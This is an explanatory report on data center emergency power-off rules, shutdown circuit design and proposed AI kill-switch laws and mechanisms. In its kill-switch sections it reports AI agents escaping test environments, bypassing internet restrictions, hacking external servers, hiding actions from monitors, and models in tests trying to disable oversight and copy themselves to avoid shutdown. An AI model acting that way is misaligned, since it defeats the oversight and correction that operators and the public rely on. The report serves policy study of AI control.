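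The exception gives an owner considerable freedom to keep the power on. Chapter 4 lists factors such as the safety of people who depend on the computing, the threat of fire to occupants, continuity of service, financial loss, reputation and the availability of a backup site. Danowski contrasts the danger that a shutdown at a hospital or emergency service could pose to the public with the danger that a fire poses to people in the building. He recommends that owners who use the exception document their analysis and get the official's approval wherever NFPA 75 is law.

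Owners may not always do so. Kaiser writes in the 2027 proposals that he has never worked on a data center project where anyone discussed the fire risk assessment. This is one contractor's experience, but he thinks very few designs begin with a detailed assessment. He wants the standard to require an approved assessment for any departure from its ordinary requirements.

Keeping the power on makes the fire harder to fight. The annex on gas recommends using the concentration meant for live electrical fires and holding it long enough for staff to find and isolate the fault. Macaulay points out that the fault can be difficult to find because sensitive detectors often trigger the gas before smoke or soot is visible, so the faulty equipment looks like everything around it. The standard also requires signs at every entrance warning that the equipment will stay live.

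The gas rule has barely changed in recent editions. Danowski quotes it from the 2013 edition, and the current text has the same wording under a new number. UL Solutions' list of the 2024 changes affecting computing equipment includes none to the power-disconnect rules. One proposal for 2027, in the file the NFPA printed in February 2026, would renumber the gas rule again.

Two of Kaiser's other proposals could have more effect. One would require a gas system in any computer room with at least two racks that each draw 50 kilowatts or more. The other would apply NFPA 75 to every computer room that exceeds 1,000 square feet, uses at least 500 kilowatts or contains a 30-kilowatt rack. If the NFPA adopted both, most large AI halls would have to shut off power automatically when gas was released, unless the owner justified an exception. Kaiser argues that AI data center equipment now costs over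 $8 million per rack and that crowded pipes and cables obstruct sprinklers. His company installs suppression systems, so it stands to gain from the change.

NFPA 75 has legal force only where a jurisdiction has adopted it, and accounts differ on how widely it has been adopted. UL Solutions reports that local jurisdictions adopt it and that insurers use it to approve computer rooms. Danowski writes that it is not always part of local building law but that designers often follow it as good practice. A reply to Shujinko says that, as far as its writer knows, no US jurisdiction has adopted it. None of these sources names a jurisdiction, so an owner has to ask the local official and the insurer whether it applies.

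NFPA 75 requires a means of disconnecting power to the computer room, whichever wiring rules the owner follows. An owner who avoids Article 645 can still come under this requirement, and would then need either to install a remote control or to meet the five conditions for omitting one.

Fire codes can also lead to a computer shutdown by stopping the cooling. Danowski describes two codes that require larger air-handling systems to have smoke detectors that shut down the fans. Under one of these, the International Mechanical Code, smoke in a shared plenum can stop every air handler connected to it, and the servers would probably have to shut down too. That code exempts systems that can't spread smoke beyond the room, so most data centers with conventional cooling units inside the hall are exempt, but those with rooftop units are not.

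### Inside an EPO circuit

Holt describes the typical cutoff as a spring-return button with contacts that are normally open. It works as follows:

1. Someone presses the button, which closes the contacts and lets current flow through a control circuit.
2. In a larger installation, the current operates a relay, a switch with several sets of contacts. These pass the signal to many breakers at once, and to the controls of the UPS and the cooling.
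3. At each breaker, the current energizes a small coil called a shunt trip. The coil releases a latch, and a spring forces the breaker open.

Johnston notes that the distribution units that feed the racks usually have a shunt trip already, which makes it easy to comply with 645.10.

This is an energize-to-trip circuit. The de-energize-to-trip alternative uses an undervoltage release, which works like the main coil in a Westinghouse reactor trip breaker. The button's contacts are normally closed, and pressing it interrupts the voltage that keeps the breaker latched, so that the spring opens it. The two circuits respond to faults in different ways:

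| Fault | Shunt trip | Undervoltage release |
|---|---|---|
| A control wire breaks | Breaker stays closed, even if someone later presses the button | Breaker opens at once |
| The control power fails | Breaker stays closed, even if someone later presses the button | Breaker opens at once |
| A short circuit bypasses the button | Breaker opens at once | Breaker stays closed, even if someone later presses the button |
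| Someone presses the button by mistake | Breaker opens | Breaker opens |

A designer worried about false trips will usually choose the shunt trip. A room's cutoff has to reach both power paths, so a false signal defeats the redundancy by shutting off both. With undervoltage releases, a loose terminal or a blown control fuse could cause such a signal. Greenwald estimates that downtime could cost several million dollars a day. According to the notes in NFPA 75, fires that need a fire crew are uncommon in computer rooms compared with many other buildings. If the shunt trip fails during a fire, someone may still be able to open the breakers by hand.

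A failed shunt-trip circuit can go unnoticed until someone needs it. NFPA 75 partly addresses this by requiring the fire alarm panel to monitor the power supply of any cutoff that needs electricity to operate, and by requiring trouble signals from the fire system to go to a place where someone is always on duty. But the panel could report a working supply even if a wire between the button and one of the breakers were broken. Finding that fault takes line monitoring or a test that opens the breaker, which operators have a reason to put off because it cuts power.

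### Accidental activations and the remedies

Almost everyone who writes about the EPO mentions accidental activations, but few give a name and a date. Ken Brill, who founded the Uptime Institute, called the result "a corporate heart attack." Consulting-Specifying Engineer mentions activations by untrained workers and by boxes stacked near the entrance, but doesn't say where they happened.

TechTarget reports two incidents at Trinity Information Services, a healthcare company in Michigan. In the spring of 2003, the company had just opened a data center and was bringing clinical applications online when an EPO activation shut the center down on Easter Sunday. Tom Roberts, who managed the facility, persuaded the local fire authority to let him bypass the system so that the buttons would do nothing unless staff reconnected them. But the building's plans contained a mistake, and a wiring loop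 he didn't know about went around the bypass. The site had another EPO activation in 2008.

Roberts was also on the AFCOM board, so he had a stake in the issue, but there is little reason to doubt that the outages happened. Two incidents at one company show that the danger is real, but not how often it occurs. There seems to be no public count of EPO activations to compare with the number of fires in which a cutoff helped.

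Owners have several ways to make accidents less likely, most of which also make the cutoff slower or less certain in a real fire:

- **Covers, locks and signs.** Holt suggests locks that break away under force, along with clear signs. A hinged cover serves a similar purpose. These cost a firefighter a second or two and stop most accidental contact, but not sabotage.
- **Relocation.** Under the 2011 rule an owner can ask to move the button from the exit into a locked room. Passers-by can't reach it, but firefighters need a key and have to know where to go.
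- **Zoning.** Separate cutoffs for separate zones limit what one mistake can shut down. The crew then has to work out which zone is on fire, or press every button.
- **Bypass.** Staff can disable the buttons during maintenance or, as at Trinity, permanently. Anyone who relies on a button without knowing about the bypass will find that nothing happens.
- **Omission.** The owner meets the five conditions in 645.10(B), or follows the ordinary wiring rules and has no duty under the NEC to install an EPO at all.

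Leaving out the button is the only one of these options that eliminates its risk of a false trip. It also means a large American data center can comply with the NEC and have no single control that cuts power to its computers. Firefighters then depend on a written procedure and on staff who know which breakers to open to make the room safe.

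## The case for AI facilities that can be forced to halt

Fire codes call for a power cutoff because live wiring endangers people fighting a fire. Some campaigners and legislators want a way to stop AI data centers because they think the computation itself could become the hazard. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An AI system may act against the wishes of the people who run it, or an intruder may take control of it.
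2. The operator then can't rely on the software that would normally stop the system, because the system or the intruder may control that software too.
3. A model can act only while it is running, and it runs only on powered chips.
4. Cutting the power therefore stops the model, whatever has happened to the software. A model might deceive its operators, but it can't talk a circuit breaker out of opening.

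Advocates mean the cutoff as a last resort, for when ordinary commands have failed or nobody trusts them to work.

There is good evidence that AI systems sometimes do things their operators didn't want. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their AI agents escaped test environments and breached other companies.

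The evidence that a stop command would fail is weaker. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He says that advanced models in controlled tests tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. Neither news report describes a case in which an operator ordered a model to stop and it kept going. A physical cutoff would be a precaution against models resisting shutdown, which researchers have seen them attempt in tests.

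The precaution is worth most if the cutoff and the software fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that the stop command fails in one emergency out of 100 and the breakers fail in one out of 20. If the failures are independent, both fail in one emergency out of 2,000. But if the breakers open on a signal from a network that an intruder already controls, whatever defeats the command may also defeat the breakers, and the chance that both fail rises toward one in 100. Attackers have already targeted similar equipment with the Triton malware, which disrupted a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 and was designed to tamper with the plant's safety controllers.

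The argument also assumes that the model is running in the building that loses power. Critics object that a copy elsewhere would keep running. Advocates answer that the most capable models still need large sites, which are hard to hide or move. They add that a cutoff could help even before an emergency, because an AI system that had to secure electricity, cooling, fuel and cooperative staff as well as access to software would need longer to prepare, and people would have more time to notice.

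Some advocates worry as much about the people using or running a model as about the model itself. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in a post on X that the British government should be able to step in if someone uses a UK data center for cyberattacks, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. In that case, the stop command might work but the operator might refuse to give it. A legal power to order a shutdown would address that refusal, whereas a breaker is a safeguard against untrustworthy software. Most proposals so far address unwilling operators.

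### Shutdown on a government order

ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an early proposal that seems to date from 2023, describes the switch mainly as a set of procedures for quickly stopping the development or use of an AI system. An engineer could use them to stop their own company's model, and a regulator could use them to stop several companies at once. There might also be an international version. If a national leader had evidence that systems trained with a certain amount of computing power were catastrophically dangerous, they would alert other leaders, and all of them would shut down systems near that level.

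Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off (EPO) button, so ControlAI is only partly right to claim that AI developers have no emergency off-buttons like those on factory equipment. But the button shuts down everything in its zone, including computing unrelated to the dangerous model, and US codes let many owners choose not to install one.

The essay also calls for drills in which all advanced AI services shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. The drills would total ten minutes a year, about twice the downtime that "five nines" allows, so no participating service could meet that target.

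#### The UK amendment

In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative member of the UK Parliament, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would add shutdown powers. He worked on it with ControlAI, and eleven other members from several parties supported it. In ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* he argues that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. The Bill itself would require some data centers to manage cyber risks and report to Ofcom, the communications regulator, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). It covers medium and large centers that serve other organizations, and very large ones that companies run for themselves.

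The text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would not create a shutdown power directly. Ministers could make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centers, or of the AI systems they use or deploy. Before using those powers, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

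- Something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant network or information system.
- An AI system that a data center uses or deploys caused the compromise or contributed to it.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk. That means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

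The definition of "used or deployed" covers only systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A model that escaped during training, before its developer had released it, would apparently not qualify. In an X post that Computer Weekly quotes, Miotti said the amendment would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on UK soil, but the amendment's text mentions superintelligence only as one of the subjects of a six-monthly report to Parliament.

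The duties on operators also cover data centers used for training, which the trigger does not cover. The regulations would have to require operators to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order, hold regular emergency exercises, and take steps before restarting to prevent a recurrence. Failure to comply would be a criminal offense.

The House of Commons debated the amendment, along with many others, on June 16, 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that went to a vote, all of which failed, and this one is not among them. The Commons then passed the Bill.

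Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. By September 11 the government had rejected the idea. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). TechRadar reports that Sobel was planning a separate AI Security Bill.

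#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House on July 23, 2026. The bill places its duties on AI companies, whereas the UK amendment places them on data center operators.

| | UK amendment NC12 | US AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Operators of data centers that train, deploy or run AI | Companies that operate a covered AI system, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
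| Which AI systems | For a shutdown order, those available to many people in the UK or to essential services | Those whose development took computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of State | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What triggers it | A compromise that involves AI and poses a catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" |
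| Required capability | Equipment to carry out an order, a secure channel for receiving it, and regular exercises | Ability to stop inference, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down |
| Penalty | Criminal offense, with no sentence specified | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |
| Challenge | High Court can vary or cancel enforcement action and order compensation | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, which doesn't suspend the order; federal appeals court within 60 days |

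The Secretary of Homeland Security could update the US definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so the thresholds might change. The bill exempts anyone who operates or supplies a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

A covered incident can be interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage; concealment by the system of its capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The Secretary could give an order only after determining that an incident had occurred, but some incidents could happen before anyone was hurt, so the power could still prevent harm.

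Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, in which the models escaped from a test. But the bill may not cover such a case, because it excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the incident began in structured testing, and the government could answer that Hugging Face's real servers were not part of the test.

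The bill also doesn't mention training runs, although it lists stopping inference among the required capabilities. The power to shut down a system might cover a model still in training, but the Secretary would have to settle that in the detailed rules.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check compliance by audit, inspection or other means. Preserving the weights fits the halted state that some AI-risk researchers want, but the bill, unlike the UK amendment, sets no conditions for restarting the model.

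The fines would hurt smaller companies much more. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, so a $20 million fine would equal about 15 days of revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue earns that much in under four hours, and it might pay for a while rather than comply if it thought the order was mistaken.

PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill, H.R. 9917, as in committee. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, August 6, 2026), Lieu urges Congress to act before the end of the year. His earlier press release cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but it doesn't give the wording of the question. In the same release, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, says he expects companies that can reliably stop their AI agents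 to win customers and enter riskier markets sooner.

According to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Department of Commerce has already used an existing export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An order can evidently work without anyone cutting the power if the company obeys and its software still works. Lieu wants the legal authority to be clearer.

#### Would an order cut the electricity?

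Neither proposal expressly requires a power cut. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention electricity, and a company could comply by building a reliable software shutdown command. Such a command would satisfy someone worried about an uncooperative company, but not someone who thinks a model might take over the software.

The UK amendment comes closer, since it would let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of an entire data center and, when enforcing the rules, close premises and turn systems off. But it doesn't define a shutdown, and it leaves the necessary equipment to later regulations. Those regulations could require breakers that disconnect the accelerators from every source of power, or treat a command in the management software as sufficient.

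Both proposals would work like an energize-to-trip circuit. An official has to recognize the emergency and send an order, and the operator has to receive it and act. If the message never arrives, the AI system keeps running. That makes the UK amendment's secure channels and regular exercises sensible. The US bill doesn't itself require drills, though the department could add them by rule.

### Using the electricity supply

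A large AI site may need hundreds of megawatts, which it normally has to request from a utility. Another group of proposals would have governments use that dependence before the site opens, during normal operation and in an emergency.

Before connecting a very large customer, a utility studies the effect on the grid and decides how much power it can supply and when. A government could add conditions to the connection, such as requiring the operator to disclose whether the site will train or run advanced models, who its main customers are, and what backup power it has. The operator might also have to show an inspector that its shutdown procedure works. An agency with the right expertise, rather than the utility, would judge whether a model was safe and tell the utility whether to proceed.

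Governments already attach conditions to electricity for computing, though for other reasons. Ireland requires new data centers to provide generating capacity. Singapore makes operators compete for a limited allocation and favors those with greener power. The utility Hydro-Québec has a special rate for cryptocurrency mining, and a customer that conceals mining when it applies for a connection can face extra costs later. Hydro-Québec's policy is a useful precedent because it treats one kind of computing differently from another.

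A utility can also arrange to curtail a running site, which means the customer must reduce its consumption on request. Hydro-Québec can tell cryptocurrency miners on two hours' notice to cut their demand to 5 percent of their recent peak, for up to 300 hours a year. Google has agreed with several US utilities to reduce its data centers' demand by up to a gigawatt in total when the grid is strained.

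Before promising to cut its power use, an operator has to work out which computing can stop. A training run can usually wait, but a hospital may depend on inference at the same site. Advocates want operators to share this information in advance, so that officials know what else a shutdown would interrupt in an emergency. Sharing it may be the most practical part of the energy proposals, since the information would be useful even if nobody ordered a shutdown.

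In an emergency, the utility could disconnect the site by opening breakers at a substation. Utilities already disconnect customers routinely. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, the grid operator ordered cuts of more than 10,000 megawatts to prevent a wider collapse. California utilities turn off lines that might start wildfires, and Kazakhstan's state grid company has cut off cryptocurrency miners during shortages. Disconnecting an AI facility would involve a new kind of decision, because in none of these cases did the utility have to judge whether a computer program was dangerous.

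A utility can disconnect a site at the substation without the AI company's cooperation or software, which is a clear advantage over ordering the company to shut down. But the site's batteries and generators would keep it computing for a day or two, or longer with fuel deliveries. A site with its own gas turbines might not need the utility at all.

Advocates of energy controls recognize this problem, and some want the conditions to cover generators, large batteries and fuel contracts as well as the grid connection. A more direct solution is to require a physical disconnect inside the site that separates the accelerators from every power source. An EPO system already does something similar for fire safety, but an AI version would also have to disconnect any batteries in the racks and prevent an automatic restart. Without such a disconnect, cutting the grid supply mainly limits how long the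 site can keep running.

### Permission that has to be renewed

Orders and utility disconnections both require somebody to act before anything stops. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a different approach, in which AI chips would stop working without a valid license. A license check could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and stores in it a public key, a number that lets the chip recognize messages from the licensing authority. The chip also contains a counter that its owner can't turn back.
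2. The authority sends a license that names the chip and allows a certain amount of use, such as 30 days of operation. It signs the license with a secret key that matches the public key in the chip.
3. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the license names this particular chip, and that nobody has used the license before. A forged, altered or reused license fails the check.
4. The counter runs down as the chip works.
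5. If the counter reaches zero before a new license arrives, the chip refuses to do further computing.

The licensing scheme resembles a de-energize-to-trip system because a chip stops working when it no longer receives a repeated signal. If an intruder cut the data center's connection to the authority, a shutdown order sent over that connection would never arrive, and the model would keep running. Under the licensing scheme, the chips could not renew their licenses over the broken connection and would stop when their current ones ran out. An operator who hid the chips from inspectors would also need a way to keep renewing their licenses.

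A reactor's breakers open as soon as their coils lose current, but a licensed chip keeps running until its license expires. If licenses last 30 days and the authority decides at a random moment to stop renewing them, the average chip has 15 days left. Even then, the expired license only stops the chip from computing and doesn't cut its power.

Shorter licenses would halt chips sooner but make the system less tolerant of faults. With one-hour licenses, every chip would stop within an hour of the authority's decision. But an hour-long outage of the licensing servers would stop every chip that relied on them, perhaps in many data centers at once. A hospital using one of those sites would consider this a false trip, even if the chips had behaved as designed.

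A designer could reduce that risk by using the reactor's voting rule. Three separate servers could issue signatures, and each chip could require signatures from any two of them to keep running. A failure at one server wouldn't stop the chips, and an intruder who controlled only one server couldn't keep them running after the other two stopped signing. The chips would still stop if a common fault disabled two of the servers.

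Licensing can also fail by letting chips run when they should halt. Someone who stole enough signing keys could issue licenses indefinitely. A flaw in the chip might let its owner skip the license check. An operator allowed to store a year's worth of licenses could keep computing for a year after the authority refused to issue more. The scheme also depends on manufacturers building secure counters and keys into their chips, and chips already in use may lack them.

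The legislative proposals of 2026 don't adopt this design. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to be able to stop its model, but it doesn't require chips that need permission to keep running. The UK amendment doesn't mention chip licenses, though its regulations on shutdown equipment could perhaps have included them.

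## The case against a power cut as the off switch

Many people who want a reliable way to stop a dangerous AI system doubt that a circuit breaker is the right one. A breaker cuts power to one building or part of one, but powerful AI systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it. Critics also argue that software can stop a model with less disruption, that other people depend on the same buildings, and that the wrong person might use the switch.

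### One model, many buildings

A company usually runs a popular model in several data centers. OpenAI, for instance, has sites for handling customers' requests in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, according to the technology site tbreak. If one site lost power, the company's software could send new requests to another.

Training runs are also becoming harder to locate because one run can now span several sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes an Atlanta data center that began operating in October 2025 and works with a sister site in Wisconsin. Both belong to a family called Fairwater, whose sites can share a single training job over a dedicated fiber network. Microsoft plans to connect more sites across the country. According to its *Infinite scale*, the largest jobs are outgrowing the power and space available at any one facility.

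In a joint run, each accelerator works on its own slice of the training data and shares its result with all the others before they all update the model together. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says that one slow part holds up the whole job while the other chips sit idle. A blackout in Atlanta, where the accelerators have no backup generators or UPS, would therefore also stall the work in Wisconsin.

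The stall might not last, because whoever controls the training software could reload the latest checkpoint and continue in Wisconsin with fewer chips. If an intruder or the model itself controlled the software, people would have to halt both sites. They could also cut the fiber between the sites, which would end the joint run but leave each site able to compute alone.

Microsoft is promoting a product here, and it doesn't say how many training runs have spanned the two states. Russinovich says nobody else has really faced the problem of training across regions, because nobody else has reached the necessary scale. If he is right, most training runs so far have been in one place, where a single halt could stop them.

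Copies of a finished model are a harder problem, because running a model takes far less equipment than training it. Fairwater uses hundreds of thousands of accelerators, in racks of up to 72 that share more than 14 terabytes of memory. A model with five trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need 5 terabytes, so one rack could probably hold a working copy. Someone who stole the weights could run them in a small facility that has no cutoff.

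TJ Marlin, who heads the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports the AI Kill Switch Act in principle but warns in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that bad actors can run open or foreign copies of AI models that no US order can reach. The British government made a similar objection when it rejected shutdown powers.

The more sites a model runs at, the less likely a power cut is to stop every copy. Suppose copies run in 20 buildings, and each building's cutoff works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 work is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so at least one copy would probably keep running. On average, the cutoffs would still remove 95 percent of the model's computing power. That would cripple a large training run or a cyberattack that needs thousands of copies working at once, but it would do much less against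 a model that can spread again from one surviving copy.

Cutting power at one site is most useful before the model's weights have been copied elsewhere. It can stop a training run there, or a model that the developer is still testing on its own machines. It can also stop an agent (a model that takes actions through other software) from acting on distant computers, if the agent runs at that site. An agent can attack a company's servers over the internet without copying its weights to them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over the internet in July 2026, OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced models' work in its research clusters, including runs that could execute code.

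Cutting the power doesn't undo what an AI agent has already done. Marlin points out that the agent may have found security flaws, written programs to exploit them and gained a foothold in somebody else's network. Defenders would still have to clean up all of that after the model stopped.

#### After the copies have spread

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers the worst case, in which a hostile AI has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of government. The paper comes from RAND, a US research organization. Vermeer leaves out power cuts to data centers because he wants methods with global reach that the United States could use quickly and alone. He examines three, and finds none of them likely to be reliable:

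- **A nuclear explosion in space.** Its electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics on the ground. But it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with strong pulses, and a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack.
- **An internet shutdown.** One way would be to disable the root servers, which support the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organizations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
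- **Programs that fight the AI.** Some would spread to the same computers and use up their capacity, while others would try to delete the AI. These programs don't exist yet, and people might lose control of them too.

RAND also ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that many participants thought the country lacked the means to respond. They said that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely.

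The RAND work supports the critics' point that a power cut has limited reach, but it also makes an early local halt look more valuable, because the later options are much worse. Vermeer says local measures are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. He suggests that authorities who can identify specific targets might cut power to a cluster of data centers or a region instead of using an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear detonation.

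### Stopping a model without cutting its power

Companies stopped powerful models several times in 2026, and none is reported to have cut power to do it. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic did so despite disagreeing with the order, and its other models stayed available.

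On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use, broadly defined, for its most capable models. It resumed training and internal use of those models on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Tribune attributes the restart to security testing, repairs, and improvements to the monitoring and shutdown systems. Neither article mentions cutting power, nor does The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

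OpenAI stopped its most capable models from using tools, and a power cut could hardly have been that selective, because a breaker shuts off a chip whether or not the model running on it has tools. The company also used the pause to have teams of AI agents test its own defenses, which it couldn't have done with the accelerators off. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from restricted environments and reached the internet, and OpenAI says it then made repairs.

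Software controls can be narrower still. Axios reports that Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a customer's whole account. The switch blocks the credentials the agent needs, and Salesforce claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

In both cases, however, the company was prepared to stop and the software eventually obeyed. Anthropic's case shows that a company may comply with an order it thinks is wrong. Neither case involved a company that refused to stop, or a model that had taken control of the system for stopping it. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research center at Cambridge, called an earlier OpenAI safety announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak. She asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight.

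Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in the September incident, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown didn't work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also describes a failed kill switch. OpenAI's staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. That was about five times the limit in a rule the company had announced a month earlier, under which staff should pause a run at once if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

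This was a failure on demand, and it supports the argument for a second means of stopping that doesn't share the first one's faults. But it is weaker evidence for a breaker in particular. Business Standard reports that when the run failed to stop by itself, staff became confused about whether they should have stopped it. A breaker that depended on the same people's decision would have been delayed just as long. It would have helped only if the alert had opened it automatically or somebody had been sure enough to press the button.

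OpenAI has since said that it wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. Those procedures will depend on its monitoring, which has had weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that test AI safety measures, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected safeguards on its production systems, but The Straits Times reports that the two organizations haven't verified the fixes.

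Anthropic's monitoring has missed simulated attacks too. The company tried it 10 times on each of 40 attacks designed to test it. According to Axios, it never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. A cutoff connected to such a monitor would have missed the same attacks. Marlin calls detection the real bottleneck. Bill Gates also thinks a kill switch is "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026).

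A breaker might still help if people knew something was wrong but could no longer trust the software. The events of 2026 don't show how likely that is, but they suggest that an operator should normally try the software first, because a software shutdown can be narrower and is easier to reverse.

### The other people who depend on the building

Microsoft says that a traditional data center runs millions of separate applications for many customers. Some may be hospitals, banks, or emergency services. Cutting the building's power to stop one AI model would stop their computers too. The South Korean battery fire of 2025 disrupted emergency services by disabling a single government facility, and a deliberate shutdown could do similar harm.

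The British government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, giving them a status comparable to energy and water systems. The designation reflects a judgment that losing them could seriously harm the country, which is a reason to keep them running, but it doesn't prohibit the government from closing one. Marlin uses the same idea to argue for a shutdown law, comparing the US bill with critical infrastructure laws in Australia and Germany. But he complains that nobody has settled who decides, how fast, or what happens if a false alarm takes down something critical.

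Suppose an official has to decide whether to halt a site. Let *C* be the harm the halt would do to everyone who depends on the site, *H* the harm it would prevent if the danger is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. Halting does more good than harm on average if

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*

If the danger would do 100 times as much harm as the halt, a 1 percent probability of that danger is enough to justify halting. If the building also runs a hospital's records and an emergency call system, the halt might do ten times as much harm, which would raise the threshold to 10 percent. Copies of the model elsewhere raise it further, because the halt might then fail to prevent the harm. If the halt had only an even chance of preventing it, the threshold would be 20 percent.

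Operators could lower the threshold for cutting power by putting AI accelerators in separate halls with their own cutoffs. Some already do much of this for other reasons. Microsoft designed Fairwater for training and running AI models, so a halt there would affect fewer unrelated customers than one at an ordinary cloud site. Fairwater's network also includes ordinary processors and storage, which could keep running during a halt if they had a separate electrical supply.

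Separate halls don't help people who rely on the AI model itself. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of millions of people had access to a model it disabled in June. It has announced partnerships to put its Claude models into products for healthcare and government, and into systems that banks and airlines use. If a bank's fraud checks depend on a model, they stop when the model stops, whether someone cuts the power or sends a command. Part of the objection therefore applies to any sudden halt.

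The main remedy is to give important services a fallback. Smith and colleagues report that participants in the RAND exercise wanted critical infrastructure to become more resilient and the government to prepare a detailed response plan before a crisis. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more broadly that resilience should be central to national AI strategy. If a hospital could switch to a different model or to its own staff, a halt would be less harmful and easier to order.

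### Misuse of the switch

Marlin warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would become a target for attackers, who might steal control of it, fake a shutdown order or demand a ransom for not using it. He thinks a company that built one without strong authentication and auditing would create a new vulnerability.

A cutoff that people can operate only on site is harder to attack remotely but slower for a government to use, especially at many sites at once. A remote signal is faster, but attackers could forge it, or block it if the machines are designed to halt when the signal disappears.

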